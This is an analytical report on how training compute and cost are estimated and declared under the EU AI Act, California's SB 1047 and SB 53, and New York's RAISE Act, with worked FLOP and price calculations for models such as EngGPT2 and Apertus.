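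Like the Commission, the Forum counts operations equally at every precision and leaves out recalculation. It also leaves out discarded versions of a model. If a developer combines several models and trains them further together, all their computation counts towards one model, but a chat model and a separate safety filter count as two. When several variants of a model exceed a threshold, the Forum would have the developer report only the best one in each six-month period. It allows approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, a limit the simple formula would narrowly fail to meet for Llama 3.1 405B.

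### Both methods on a real model

EngGPT2 is a mixture-of-experts model from Engineering Group, an Italian technology company. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) gives the chip-hours and utilisation for the model's training on Nvidia A100 chips, which have a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second.

| Phase | Chip-hours | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 235,000 | 21% | 5.5 × 10^22 |
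| Training on long texts | 2,000 | 14% | 3.1 × 10^20 |
| Mid-training on selected data | 12,000 | 8% | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| Post-training | 4,000 | Below 10% | 3.6 × 10^20 |
| Total | 253,000 | | 5.7 × 10^22 |

The pre-training figure, for instance, is 235,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.21.

The model has about 3 billion active parameters and trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, so the architecture method gives 6 × (3 × 10^9) × (2.5 × 10^12) = 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The hardware estimate is 1.27 times as high. Part of the gap comes from rounding the parameter count. Ciarfaglia and colleagues also state that 20.27% of the 16 billion parameters are active, or about 3.2 billion, which raises the architecture estimate to 4.9 × 10^22 FLOP. Some of the rest could come from attention or from hours when the chips ran below the average rate.

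The result would be much less certain without the published utilisation. The same chip-hours give 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 1.4 × 10^23 at 50%, the rate in the Commission's worked examples. The 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models lies between these totals. The developers classify EngGPT2 as general-purpose even though their own total is below the threshold, which is possible because the threshold is only indicative.

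The same problem arises near the threshold for systemic risk. *Apertus* (2025) describes a dense Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The simple formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developers' more detailed count gives 6.74 × 10^24. They also report about 6 million chip-hours on Nvidia GH200 chips, a figure they call an underestimate. If each chip has the H100's peak speed, those hours give 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP at 30% utilisation but 1.07 × 10^25 at 50%, which is over the threshold. The developers' count implies utilisation of about 32%.

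An official also cannot safely reuse a utilisation rate from an earlier run. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes training the project's 70-billion-parameter model on another 2 trillion tokens. This took 1.5 million logged chip-hours, almost twice as many per token as the first run. Applying the first run's 32% utilisation rate to these hours gives about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the 8.4 × 10^23 that the formula gives.

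### How large the errors are

Gaps like these are normal. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates from Epoch AI's database, for models whose developers had disclosed enough to use both methods. The methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Even when some of the inputs are guesses, the two methods usually agree within a factor of two, so a gap smaller than that is weak evidence of misreporting.

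The arithmetic is probably not the main source of error. *TokenJoule* (2026) compared predicted operations and memory traffic with readings from counters built into the chips. Over 151 short runs, the average error was 3.3% on A100 chips and 6.6% on H100s. Those runs covered single steps of training or text generation, whereas a months-long training run also involves restarts, configuration changes and gaps in the records. Epoch AI also warns that some software for counting operations treats a multiplication and an addition as one operation, which halves the total.

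Erben and colleagues propose taking the geometric mean of the two estimates, though their annex names the harmonic mean instead. For EngGPT2, both means come to about 5 × 10^22. The true value may not be close to this, because any work that both estimates leave out is also missing from their mean.

#### What the 30% tolerance allows

The European Commission relies on the provider's best judgement of how accurate an estimate is, but expects the provider to document its method, its assumptions and the uncertainty. The 30% margin is a share of the reported figure, so the true total can be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3 times that figure:

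| Reported figure | Range of true totals within the margin |
|---|---|
| 7.7 × 10^24 | 5.4 × 10^24 to 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 8 × 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25 |
| 1.4 × 10^25 | 9.8 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25 |

A reported total between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 could therefore reflect a true total above the threshold. The company that declared 8 × 10^24 is in this range, so its model could be above the threshold even if it had counted all the right activities and its estimate was within the margin. Similarly, a provider that reports between 10^25 and about 1.4 × 10^25 may have a model below the threshold.

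The margin is smaller than the usual difference between the two methods' estimates. If the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the higher one is 40% above the lower, but the lower one is only 29% below the higher. Cautious providers therefore have a reason to report the higher estimate, which is just within the margin even if the lower one is right. A provider that reports the lower estimate is outside the margin if the higher one is right.

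Outsiders can rarely be this precise. Epoch AI's highest confidence grade for estimates in its database means a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of three. For an estimate of 10^25 FLOP, that is a range from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Reinforcement learning

Both methods work best for pre-training. That was enough when legislators drafted the AI Act, because pre-training then took 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Reinforcement learning has since become a larger part of the total for some models. Erben and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model that used about 20% of its compute after pre-training. But EngGPT2's post-training, which also included ordinary fine-tuning, took less than 1% of its total.

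The attempts that a model writes during reinforcement learning are known as rollouts. The basic formula covers training on them but not generating them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) extends it by adding up three items for each rollout token:

- 2 operations per parameter to generate the token
- 2 for a reference model, which helps keep the model from changing too much
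- 6 to train on the token

Reinforcement learning takes a total of 10 operations per parameter, so a developer that used the usual 6 would miss 40% of the compute in this phase. The developer's estimate of total training compute would be 8% too low if reinforcement learning made up 20% of the true total, and 20% too low if it made up half. An error of 20% would use up most of the Commission's margin.

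The gap grows if the developer discards rollouts. If it trains on only one token in ten, it performs 20 operations per parameter to generate ten tokens and 6 to train on the one it keeps. Even without a reference model, the basic formula would then omit more than three quarters of the operations.

The hardware method includes rollouts if they run on the developer's own chips, but it needs a separate utilisation figure for them. A model generates text one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's capacity idle. Ciarfaglia and colleagues found that utilisation in post-training stayed well below 10%. Applying the 21% from pre-training to those 4,000 chip-hours would have overestimated the phase's compute by a factor of 2.6. The training chips can also sit idle. *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that their output depends partly on how quickly completed rollouts arrive.

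Some developers may also generate rollouts and train on the same chips, using different number formats. Current tools cannot measure utilisation separately for programs that share a chip. In such cases, Erben and colleagues suggest using the chip's peak speed for the least precise format, accepting that this may overestimate the total.

A log of all rollout tokens, including discarded ones, would let a developer apply the extended formula without knowing the utilisation. But even open projects do not always keep full records of post-training. Apertus 1.5, which published its weights, data and code, did not log its post-training chip-hours.

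## Applying thresholds set in money

To apply a cost threshold, the developer multiplies the hours its chips ran, which the hardware method also counts, by a price per chip-hour and compares the result with a sum set in the law. A developer with good billing records doesn't need to know the chips' utilisation. The difficulty is choosing the price, which depends on the date, the provider and the contract. Two careful people can reasonably choose different prices for the same finished run, even though its number of operations is fixed.

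An H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, it performs 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so a training run of just over 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. The run costs $140 million at $2 per chip-hour and $98 million at $1.40. A law with a $100 million threshold would apply at the first price but not at the second.

| Utilisation | Chip-hours | Cost at $1.40 | Cost at $2 | Price at which the run costs $100 million |
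|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94 million | $131 million | $187 million | $1.07 |
| 40% | 70 million | $98 million | $140 million | $1.42 |
| 50% | 56 million | $79 million | $112 million | $1.78 |

Efficient developers also pay less for the same operations. At $1.40 an hour, a developer with 30% utilisation would exceed the threshold and one with 40% would not, even if they trained identical models.

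### The tests in California and New York

California's vetoed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), combined a cost threshold with a compute threshold. It applied to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations if that computing power cost more than $100 million at "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". The developer had to assess this cost itself, and do so reasonably. Since a model had to exceed both thresholds, the cost threshold could only narrow the bill's scope.

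A separate test for anyone who fine-tuned a covered model required at least 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost above $10 million. On the example's assumptions, that many operations take 21 million chip-hours, or $42 million at $2 an hour. The price would have to fall to 47 cents an hour before the cost condition excluded anyone who met the operation count, so the operation count would have determined the result in nearly every case.

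SB 1047 also tied some fines to the price of compute. For the most serious violations, a first fine could reach 10% of the training compute's market cost, and later ones 30%. A developer would therefore have had reason to argue for a low price both to stay under the cost threshold and to reduce any fines.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, used the same pair of thresholds for its main test when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It defined compute cost more narrowly, as the cost of the final training run at average published US prices for cloud compute when training began. It also added a $5 million test for distilled models. The act's duties applied only to a "large developer", defined as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total compute costs on such models.

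California's SB 53 dropped the training-cost threshold. The copy of the act in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model by its operation count alone. The act uses a money threshold only to decide which developers have the further duties of a "large frontier developer". A developer falls in this group if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control.

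New York's 2026 amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) replaces the entire earlier article. The new definitions contain no compute-cost or distillation test. The only remaining money test for who has duties is the $500 million revenue test, which uses the same terms as California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also describes the change as a move from a compute-based to a revenue-based definition of a large developer.

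| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | SB 53, and RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for a model | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | More than 10^26 operations |
| Money test for models built on others | Fine-tuning: more than $10 million, with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | Distillation: more than $5 million, with no minimum operation count | None |
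| Money test for the company | None | More than $100 million in total compute costs for frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue, with affiliates, for the further duties |
| Price to use | Average market price of cloud compute when training starts | Average published US price of cloud compute when training starts | None needed |

### New York's lost distillation test

Of these provisions, only the $5 million test specifically targets developers that distil another company's model. It treated a distilled model as a frontier model if the teacher had passed the main test and the student's compute cost exceeded $5 million. At $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the test could cover students trained with less than a twenty-fifth of the compute in the main threshold. At $3.53 an hour, it would have covered students trained with only 2 × 10^24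 FLOP. A rise in rental prices alone would therefore have brought smaller models under the law.

The student in the earlier example, trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, would have cost about $11 million at $2 an hour. To find out whether it was a frontier model, its developer would have needed to know three things about the teacher:

- whether its training had used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million
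- whether it was larger than the student
- whether the student's capabilities were "similar or equivalent" to its own

The owner of a closed teacher model usually doesn't disclose the answers to the first two questions, and the bill gave no method for judging the third. The bill also defined distillation as a supervised learning technique, so it was arguable whether the definition covered a teacher that only scores a student's attempts during reinforcement learning. The teacher also had to be a frontier model under the main test, so a model distilled from another distilled model might not be covered.

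The $5 million test for distillation would mainly have affected companies that had already spent heavily on frontier models, because it extended their duties to the smaller models they distilled. The law firm Burgher Gray objected in *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) that the test was too low, giving the example of a start-up with $30 million in capital that spends $5 million on distillation and then has to write a full safety protocol. But the bill put that duty on large developers, and this start-up could not have spent the $100 million on compute needed to qualify as one. An earlier New York State Senate print had included the $5 million figure in the definition of a large developer, next to the $100 million one, which may explain some of the confusion.

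When Governor Hochul signed the original act, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her complaint was about the whole bill, but it also fits the distillation test. Under the amended act, a distilled model is a frontier model only if it exceeds the same 10^26-operation threshold as any other model.

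### Which market price

Both cost tests relied on an average price, but neither named an index or explained how to calculate the average. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* compared an index of actual transactions, at $2.74 per chip-hour, with the median of 36 advertised rates, at $3.53. New York's bill specified published prices, which suggests the advertised rates. California's bill specified only market prices, so a developer could have argued for the lower figure.

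At 40% utilisation, the run in the example costs more than $100 million at either price. If the developer trained with 8-bit numbers, which roughly double the chip's peak speed, and still achieved 40% utilisation, the run would take 35 million chip-hours and cost $96 million at the transaction price or $124 million at the advertised one. Whether the law applied would then depend on which of these prices counts as "published".

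Prices differ much more between individual providers. *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026), by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, lists rates from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour. A simple average gives a small marketplace the same weight as Amazon, while an average weighted by sales requires figures that providers rarely publish. Since the bills asked only for a reasonable assessment, a regulator would probably have had to show that the developer's choice was unreasonable, which is difficult when prices vary this much.

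The starting date can matter even more. The investor Tunguz reported in April 2026 that the rental price of Nvidia's newer B200 chip had risen from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks. If a B200 has a peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second and runs at 40% utilisation, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 28 million chip-hours. The run would cost $64 million if it began before the rise and $138 million if it began after. *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026) also reports that Nebius raised its published hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% on 1 October.

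Fixing the price of compute at the start of training lets a developer work out whether it will cross the threshold before it spends the money. But it gives the developer a reason to begin a run early, on a few chips, while prices are low. An official would then have to decide, perhaps years later, when training really began and find out the market price on that day.

A law could avoid some of these disputes by naming a price index. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes one candidate, an hourly weighted average of prices from large clouds, smaller providers and marketplaces, combined with surveys of contract prices. Everyone would then use the same price for the H100, A100 and B200. The index would not help with chips that their makers keep for themselves, which have no rental price.

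### What the developer actually paid

Under these bills, a developer would have had to value its computing hours at the market price, whatever it had actually paid, so an invoice would have proved only the number of hours. Using the market price prevents some kinds of avoidance, and its effect depends on how the developer obtained its chips.

Large customers negotiate discounts, and long contracts can lock in an old price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that H100 rental prices had risen by 40%. A developer that had signed a long contract at $1.40 before such a rise would pay $98 million for the run in the example, but the run's cost for legal purposes would be $192 million at October's transaction price of $2.74.

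**Owned chips.** A developer that owns its chips has no hourly bill. If each chip cost $30,000, spreading that over six years of continuous use gives 57 cents an hour, and the run in the example costs $40 million. Spreading it over four years gives 86 cents an hour and $60 million. Electricity, buildings and idle time would add to both totals. The choice of four or six years is an accounting judgement, and market prices may not match it. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, rental prices in 2026 were 9% to 143% higher than an even decline over a six-year life would imply. New York's definition referred to the cost "incurred to pay for compute", which fits rented chips better than owned ones, but the instruction to use cloud prices suggests that the legislature meant to cover both.

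**Affiliates.** A cloud company can charge its own AI subsidiary almost any price. Internal prices can also be low for ordinary reasons. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a Chinese market report, found a university charging 1.2 yuan an hour for a chip that a commercial platform rented out at 1.92. It attributes the gap to different costs and subsidies, and warns against comparing the two. A similar discount on a $2 rate would cut the cost of the run in the example to $88 million. Valuing the hours at market prices removes this advantage, if the official can find out how many hours the affiliate supplied.

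**Licences and API fees.** Market pricing does not cover what a developer pays for someone else's model or data. If a closed teacher model charged $1 per million tokens, the 10 trillion tokens in the earlier example would cost $10 million. That sum would appear on an invoice, but only the teacher's owner would know how many operations it took to generate the tokens. The New York bill counted only compute used in the final training run, and SB 1047 counted only computing power used to train the model, so both would probably have excluded this fee and any licence fee for another company's weights.

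### A broader way to count cost

Casper and colleagues would count such purchases, because the amount paid is unambiguous and an auditor can check it. Their rules on free resources, safety work and estimates belong to a set of seven principles for counting both cost and compute, which the two bills followed only in part:

| Principle | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Count all the technical costs and compute that a project uses | Counts compute used to train the model | Counts only the final training run |
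| 2. Leave out open resources that others provide free | Has the same effect for cost | Has the same effect for cost |
| 3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society | No exemption | No exemption |
| 4. Allow reasonable estimates | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Require an itemised report that others can audit | No; the annual audit covers safety duties | No |
| 6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which is enough | No; a model must pass both | No for the main test; the distillation test uses cost alone |
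| 7. Update the thresholds and counting rules regularly | Operation counts yearly from 2027; dollar sums follow consumer prices | No provision |

The sixth principle makes the greatest difference. Text written by a model is cheaper than text written by people, but producing it takes a lot of computation. A developer can therefore stay under a single threshold by switching from one kind of text to the other. If exceeding either of two thresholds were enough for a model to be covered, the developer would have to keep both computation and cost down. The two bills cover a model only if it exceeds both, so a developer can avoid coverage by keeping either figure low.

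However, their definition of development excludes human labour, operations and hardware purchases. A data set bought from a contractor would presumably count, but the same text written by the developer's own staff might not. A cost threshold based on these principles would need a rule for data produced in-house and a way to price chips the developer already owns.

The itemised report in the fifth principle would at least make such choices visible, because the developer would have to list and justify each estimate and exemption. An official could then challenge the price of a chip-hour or the treatment of a licence fee separately, instead of guessing how the developer reached a single total.

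Erben and colleagues are more sceptical of a cost threshold, which they consider feasible but harder to implement than a compute threshold and with "little upside". They first object that a regulator would have to keep adjusting it for the price of computation as well as for better algorithms. They estimate that the price of a FLOP falls by a factor of about 1.35 each year. At that rate, the cost of the $140 million run in the example would fall below $100 million in a little over a year. SB 1047's adjustment for consumer prices would normally have raised the threshold in the meantime, widening the gap.

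In 2026, however, rental prices rose. Asianet Newsable reports increases since January of 35% for the H100 and 160% for the H200, another Nvidia chip. Erben and colleagues put the equivalent of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million, or $1 per chip-hour on the assumptions used here. At October's transaction price, the same operations would cost $19 million. Their objection is therefore stronger than they make it, because a regulator could not even know in advance whether to adjust up or down.

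They also object that nobody has settled which costs to include, such as salaries and experiments, and that cost estimates are very uncertain. The two US bills addressed the first problem by counting only the cost of compute. But this reduced the cost test to chip time multiplied by a debatable price. It also left out what a developer buys from others, the one thing that can be measured better in money than in operations. A cost threshold seems worthwhile only if it counts those purchases and applies independently of the compute threshold.

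### Why revenue is easier to check

Regulators can apply the revenue test in California and New York without estimating the price of a chip-hour. Companies already prepare annual accounts for tax authorities, lenders and investors, and outside auditors check those of listed companies and many private ones. The test uses revenue from a year that has already ended, so a developer can know its status before it starts training. The developer also doesn't need confidential information from an unrelated company that sold it data or a model, because that company's revenue doesn't count.

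A company whose financial year ends in June still has to rearrange its figures to fit the calendar year. The acts count a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates, so a group cannot keep the developer below the threshold by moving sales into a sister company. But they do not specify whether to include sales between affiliates, which consolidated accounts normally leave out. If one affiliate sells $300 million of computing to another, which sells $400 million of services to the public, the group's gross revenue is $700 million with the internal sale and $400 million without it.

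The acts also leave "control" undefined, so an official may have to decide whether a large investor with a minority stake controls a developer. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets out a filing that would help, because privately held developers must name everyone who owns 5% or more. But only large frontier developers have to file it, so a company that wrongly believes it is below $500 million will not submit the list of owners that might show it is over the threshold.

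The greater weakness is that revenue may have little to do with training. A new company could raise $2 billion from investors, train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and have almost no revenue. It would be a frontier developer but would not have the further duties, such as publishing a safety framework. A retailer's AI subsidiary that trained a model with just over 10^26 FLOP would have those duties because of its parent's revenue. Even a fast-growing company takes on the further duties only in the calendar year after its revenue passes $500 million.

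In SB 53's findings, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need further legislation. SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the act's definitions, including that of a large frontier developer, which should apply to "well-resourced" companies. The department must consider how simple each definition is to apply and whether outsiders can verify it. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

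## Declaring the figure: what, when and to whom

EU law requires a provider to send the Commission a compute figure once it expects a model to pass 10^25 FLOP. California and New York leave developers to determine whether they exceed the threshold, and the documents they then publish need not include a figure.

### The European procedure

The European Commission expects a provider to estimate its cumulative training compute before it starts the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, Article 52(1) of the AI Act requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. The notification can therefore be due months before anyone outside the company can use the model. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the working paper that preceded the guidelines did not cover this duty in detail.

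The provider must give its estimate in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how it arrived at the number, including any approximations it made where it lacked precise information. Two significant figures suggest more precision than the estimate has, since rounding changes the number by 5% at most, while the estimate may be off by 30%. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain that providers submit the notification through EU SEND, a platform that keeps the documents confidential.

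A provider whose estimate is below the threshold does not have to notify, but it must keep tracking its actual and expected compute. Suppose the company with the 8 × 10^24 FLOP student plans to generate 4 trillion tokens of synthetic text with its 200-billion-parameter teacher. That adds 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, for an expected total of 9.6 × 10^24, so no notification is due. Partway through, the company finds the text worse than it had hoped and decides to generate 10 trillion tokens instead, so it can be more selective. The expected total is now 1.2 × 10^25, and the two weeks start on the day of that decision, even if the company has generated only a fraction of the text.

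Monitoring continues after release because the Commission counts everything from the start of the large pre-training run through every later update by the same provider as one model. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP that receives 3 × 10^23 FLOP of further training each quarter would pass the threshold with its fourth update, about a year later. A cautious provider would count these updates. A provider could object that recital 111 counts only activities "prior to deployment", but the Commission's instruction to monitor compute over the model's entire lifecycle makes little sense on that reading.

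### Arguing that the model is an exception

A provider whose model exceeds the threshold may send arguments with its notification that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The usual argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The provider must support this with what it knows at the time about the model's capabilities, such as benchmark results or forecasts of those results based on smaller training runs. The European Commission also strongly advises including other details that bear on capability, such as the model's architecture, number of parameters, number of training examples and training techniques.

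These are the inputs to the architecture method. An official who has them can estimate the model's compute independently, which the two items in an ordinary notification may not allow. A provider that contests its classification may therefore disclose far more about its total compute than one that accepts it.

The provider's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so a model of a given ability becomes easier to exempt as the field advances. It also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a better case than one whose model used 8 × 10^25.

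Erben and colleagues expect providers to find the demonstration difficult before training, when there is no model to test. They suggest comparing the planned model's architecture or functions with those of existing models. That seems like weak evidence when the provider is spending heavily to improve on existing models.

If the Commission intends to reject the provider's arguments, it sends the provider a draft decision and hears its reply. The provider's duties apply from the time the model meets the condition for systemic risk, and filing arguments does not suspend them, so a rejection confirms duties already in force. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the Commission relied on information that proves substantially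 incomplete or incorrect. A compute estimate that later proves much too low could well require a new notification.

### Failing to notify

If a provider fails to give a required notification, the Commission can classify the model anyway and fine the provider under Article 101. The provider's duties then date back to when the model first met the condition. But when a model is below the threshold and the Commission designates it for its capabilities or impact, the duties start only when the provider is told of the decision. A company that conceals a large training run may therefore also have missed months of required risk assessments and incident reports.

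The Commission has been able to make these classification decisions since 2 August 2025, a year before it could impose fines. It expected providers that were training a systemic-risk model on that date, or planning to train one, to notify it within two weeks.

The European Commission has not explained how it would treat an honest mistake. A provider may estimate 9 × 10^24 FLOP by a sound method, stay within the 30% tolerance and still have a true total of 1.1 × 10^25. The threshold applies to the actual computation, so the model is over it. But the provider would be hard to fault for not reporting what it did not know, since the two weeks run from the moment the threshold is met "or it becomes known that it will be met". The provider's best protection would be a dated record of its assumptions.

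### When a provider knows

The European Commission considers a notification due once a provider can reasonably foresee that its model is reasonably likely to meet the threshold. Erben and colleagues try to locate this moment by dividing a model's development into six points:

| Point | Usual timing | What the provider knows | Drawback of notifying then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Design concepts, approximate number of parameters, maximum compute available | Very high uncertainty |
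| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Architecture, rough number of parameters, amount of data | Compute estimate still very uncertain |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Architecture and settings that have worked in smaller runs | Method may still change |
| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, committed chips | Regulator has little time to prepare |
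| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use | Late for prevention |
| Completion | Usually 2 to 6 months after the start | Final total | Too late for prevention |

Erben and colleagues prefer the point of resource commitment, when the provider has a reliable estimate but has not yet spent most of the compute. Their timings are rough. The study's executive summary puts sufficient certainty at one to three weeks before pre-training, while elsewhere the study recommends a first notification when the company settles its compute allocation, typically three to four weeks before. They acknowledge that developers disclose little about their planning and that much of their guidance rests on limited data and informal conversations with employees.

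A difference of a week or two matters because the provider has only two weeks to notify the Commission. If it commits its chips three days before training, the deadline falls on the eleventh day of the run. On the Commission's assumption of 50% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would by then have performed a little under half of 10^25 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 would have passed the threshold in under two and a half days, more than a week before the deadline. In that case, only the words "without delay" oblige the provider to notify sooner, and an official would have to show that the provider could have done so.

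A single trigger point also makes every company notify at the same stage, however far its plan is from the threshold. A company that plans a run of 10^26 FLOP, and could be wrong by a factor of three, still expects to use at least 3.3 × 10^25, so it can foresee crossing the threshold while it is ordering chips, perhaps a year ahead. A company planning 1.1 × 10^25 may remain unsure until training is well under way. The Commission's wording seems to require the first company to notify long before resource commitment. Erben and colleagues would regard the infrastructure stage as generally too early because the total is uncertain, but that uncertainty matters little when every plausible total is above the threshold.

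#### Training without a clear start

Some developers may move towards continuous training, in which they keep updating a model instead of training it in separate runs. A developer that does this never commits to the whole amount at once. Erben and colleagues suggest that the developer should give notice when it commits to a training programme that it projects will pass the threshold within a defined period.

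The length of that period largely determines when the notification is due. Suppose a developer adds 5 × 10^23 FLOP a month, so that it reaches 10^25 after 20 months. The notification is due in month 8 if the period is one year, and in month 17 if it is three months. Erben and colleagues do not propose a length, and the Commission's guidelines contain no such rule. Read literally, the duty to notify once the provider can foresee crossing the threshold could apply in the first month, if the developer had already decided to continue at that rate for two years.

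Large-scale post-training raises a similar problem. A developer that extends an existing model can skip designing an architecture and perhaps many of the experiments, so several of the six points disappear or happen almost at once. If the existing model came from another company, the developer needs to know the figure for the original training to tell whether that figure and its own additions will together exceed the threshold. Erben and colleagues propose that the developer notify as soon as it is reasonably certain that they will.

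### What the notification should contain

A number and a description of the method leave an official with little to check. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers send enough evidence for the regulator to validate the estimate. At the resource-commitment stage, they would expect a provider to have:

- the type and number of chips it has allocated to each phase of training
- the utilisation it expects in each phase, based on its scaling experiments, and the number format it will use
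- its estimation method and assumptions, including the model's architecture, the size of the data set and the expected rate of hardware failures
- the shortest and longest training times it has planned for
- a timetable with milestones and an expected completion date

With this list, an official could calculate the total twice, once from the chips and once from the model's size, and compare the results. The official could use the milestones to decide when to ask for an update. Erben and colleagues cite Meta's published account of training Llama 3 as an example of such documentation, although it lacks a specific timetable and complete information on the training data. They also mention that a regulator could ask a provider to predict the finished model's test results, to see how well the provider understands what it is building.

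The description of the method that the Commission requires might include some of these details. But a provider could probably satisfy the guidelines by saying only that it multiplied six by the number of active parameters and the number of tokens, without giving either number.

Erben and colleagues also propose that the provider report again after training, and once more when the model is final. The Commission's guidelines do not include a second notification for the final total. The figure on file may therefore be a forecast from before the run, even after the provider has measured what it actually used.

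### Documentation that every provider keeps

Final figures should appear in the technical documentation that Article 53 requires of general-purpose model providers, including those whose models are far below 10^25 FLOP. Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain. According to Erben and colleagues' summary, this includes the computational resources used for training (for example, the number of FLOP), the training time, the known or estimated energy consumption, and the design of the model and its training process. An official could use the training time and energy consumption to check the compute figure.

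The provider keeps this documentation up to date throughout the model's life but hands it over only when the AI Office asks. According to the European Commission, national authorities can have the Office request it for them if they need it for their own supervision.

The figure in the file may not be the one an official needs. A provider that believes its model has no systemic risk may record the smaller of the European Commission's two counts, which leaves out the generation of training text. The company in the running example would then record 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and an official could not tell from that number that the teacher had used a further 4 × 10^24. The official would also have to request the cumulative estimate and the assumptions behind it.

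Article 53(2) exempts providers from keeping the Annex XI documentation if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and certain other information, unless the model has systemic risk. A developer that qualifies and estimates its total compute at 9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore has no Annex XI documentation to give the AI Office. Many open projects publish their training details anyway, as the makers of Apertus did, but they choose what to include.

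### Self-classification in the United States

Under New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a company can become a frontier developer, with the attached duties, as soon as training starts. It does not have to announce this, but it must publish a transparency report when it releases the model, which is its first routine publication.

That report must give the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use, and the developer's website and a way to contact it. Large frontier developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. Neither requirement covers training compute. Morrison Foerster describes the frameworks and transparency reports under California's SB 53 as identical, so a developer can also publish those documents in California without giving a compute figure.

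Publishing a report under either law implies that the developer considers its model to be over 10^26 operations, but the exact figure and the method of counting stay inside the company. National Law Review advises developers to prepare a "coverage memorandum" that records their computing assumptions, their affiliates' revenue, their connections to New York and any exceptions they rely on. An investigator would naturally ask for such a memorandum, but the RAISE Act does not require a company to write or file one.

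The act's penalties also give smaller companies less reason to be careful. The Attorney General can seek the act's million-dollar penalties for failures by large frontier developers, and Davis Polk likewise describes enforcement in terms of those developers. A start-up that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and wrongly concluded that it had used fewer would have breached its duties, but this provision sets no penalty for it.

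#### New York's disclosure statement

From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The New York State Senate's text of the section requires the statement to give:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business
- its main address and its offices in the state
- its owners, with a 5% cut-off for privately held companies, which must also list those who held that much in the past five years, and a 50% cut-off for publicly traded ones
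- three contacts, the first of whom answers government inquiries

The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information becomes materially out of date. It also pays a share of the cost of running the office that administers the act. The state has already opened an online portal for registration, according to National Law Review.

The statement identifies who is responsible for a model but does not have to include a figure for training compute. The office could add that figure to its form without new legislation, because developers must include "all the information required by the office". New York would then have a declared figure from every developer that registers.

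A company that fails to file or to correct false information faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day. That is $365,000 a year, less than a tenth of a percent of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. Most of the deterrence would therefore have to come from the Attorney General's larger penalties.

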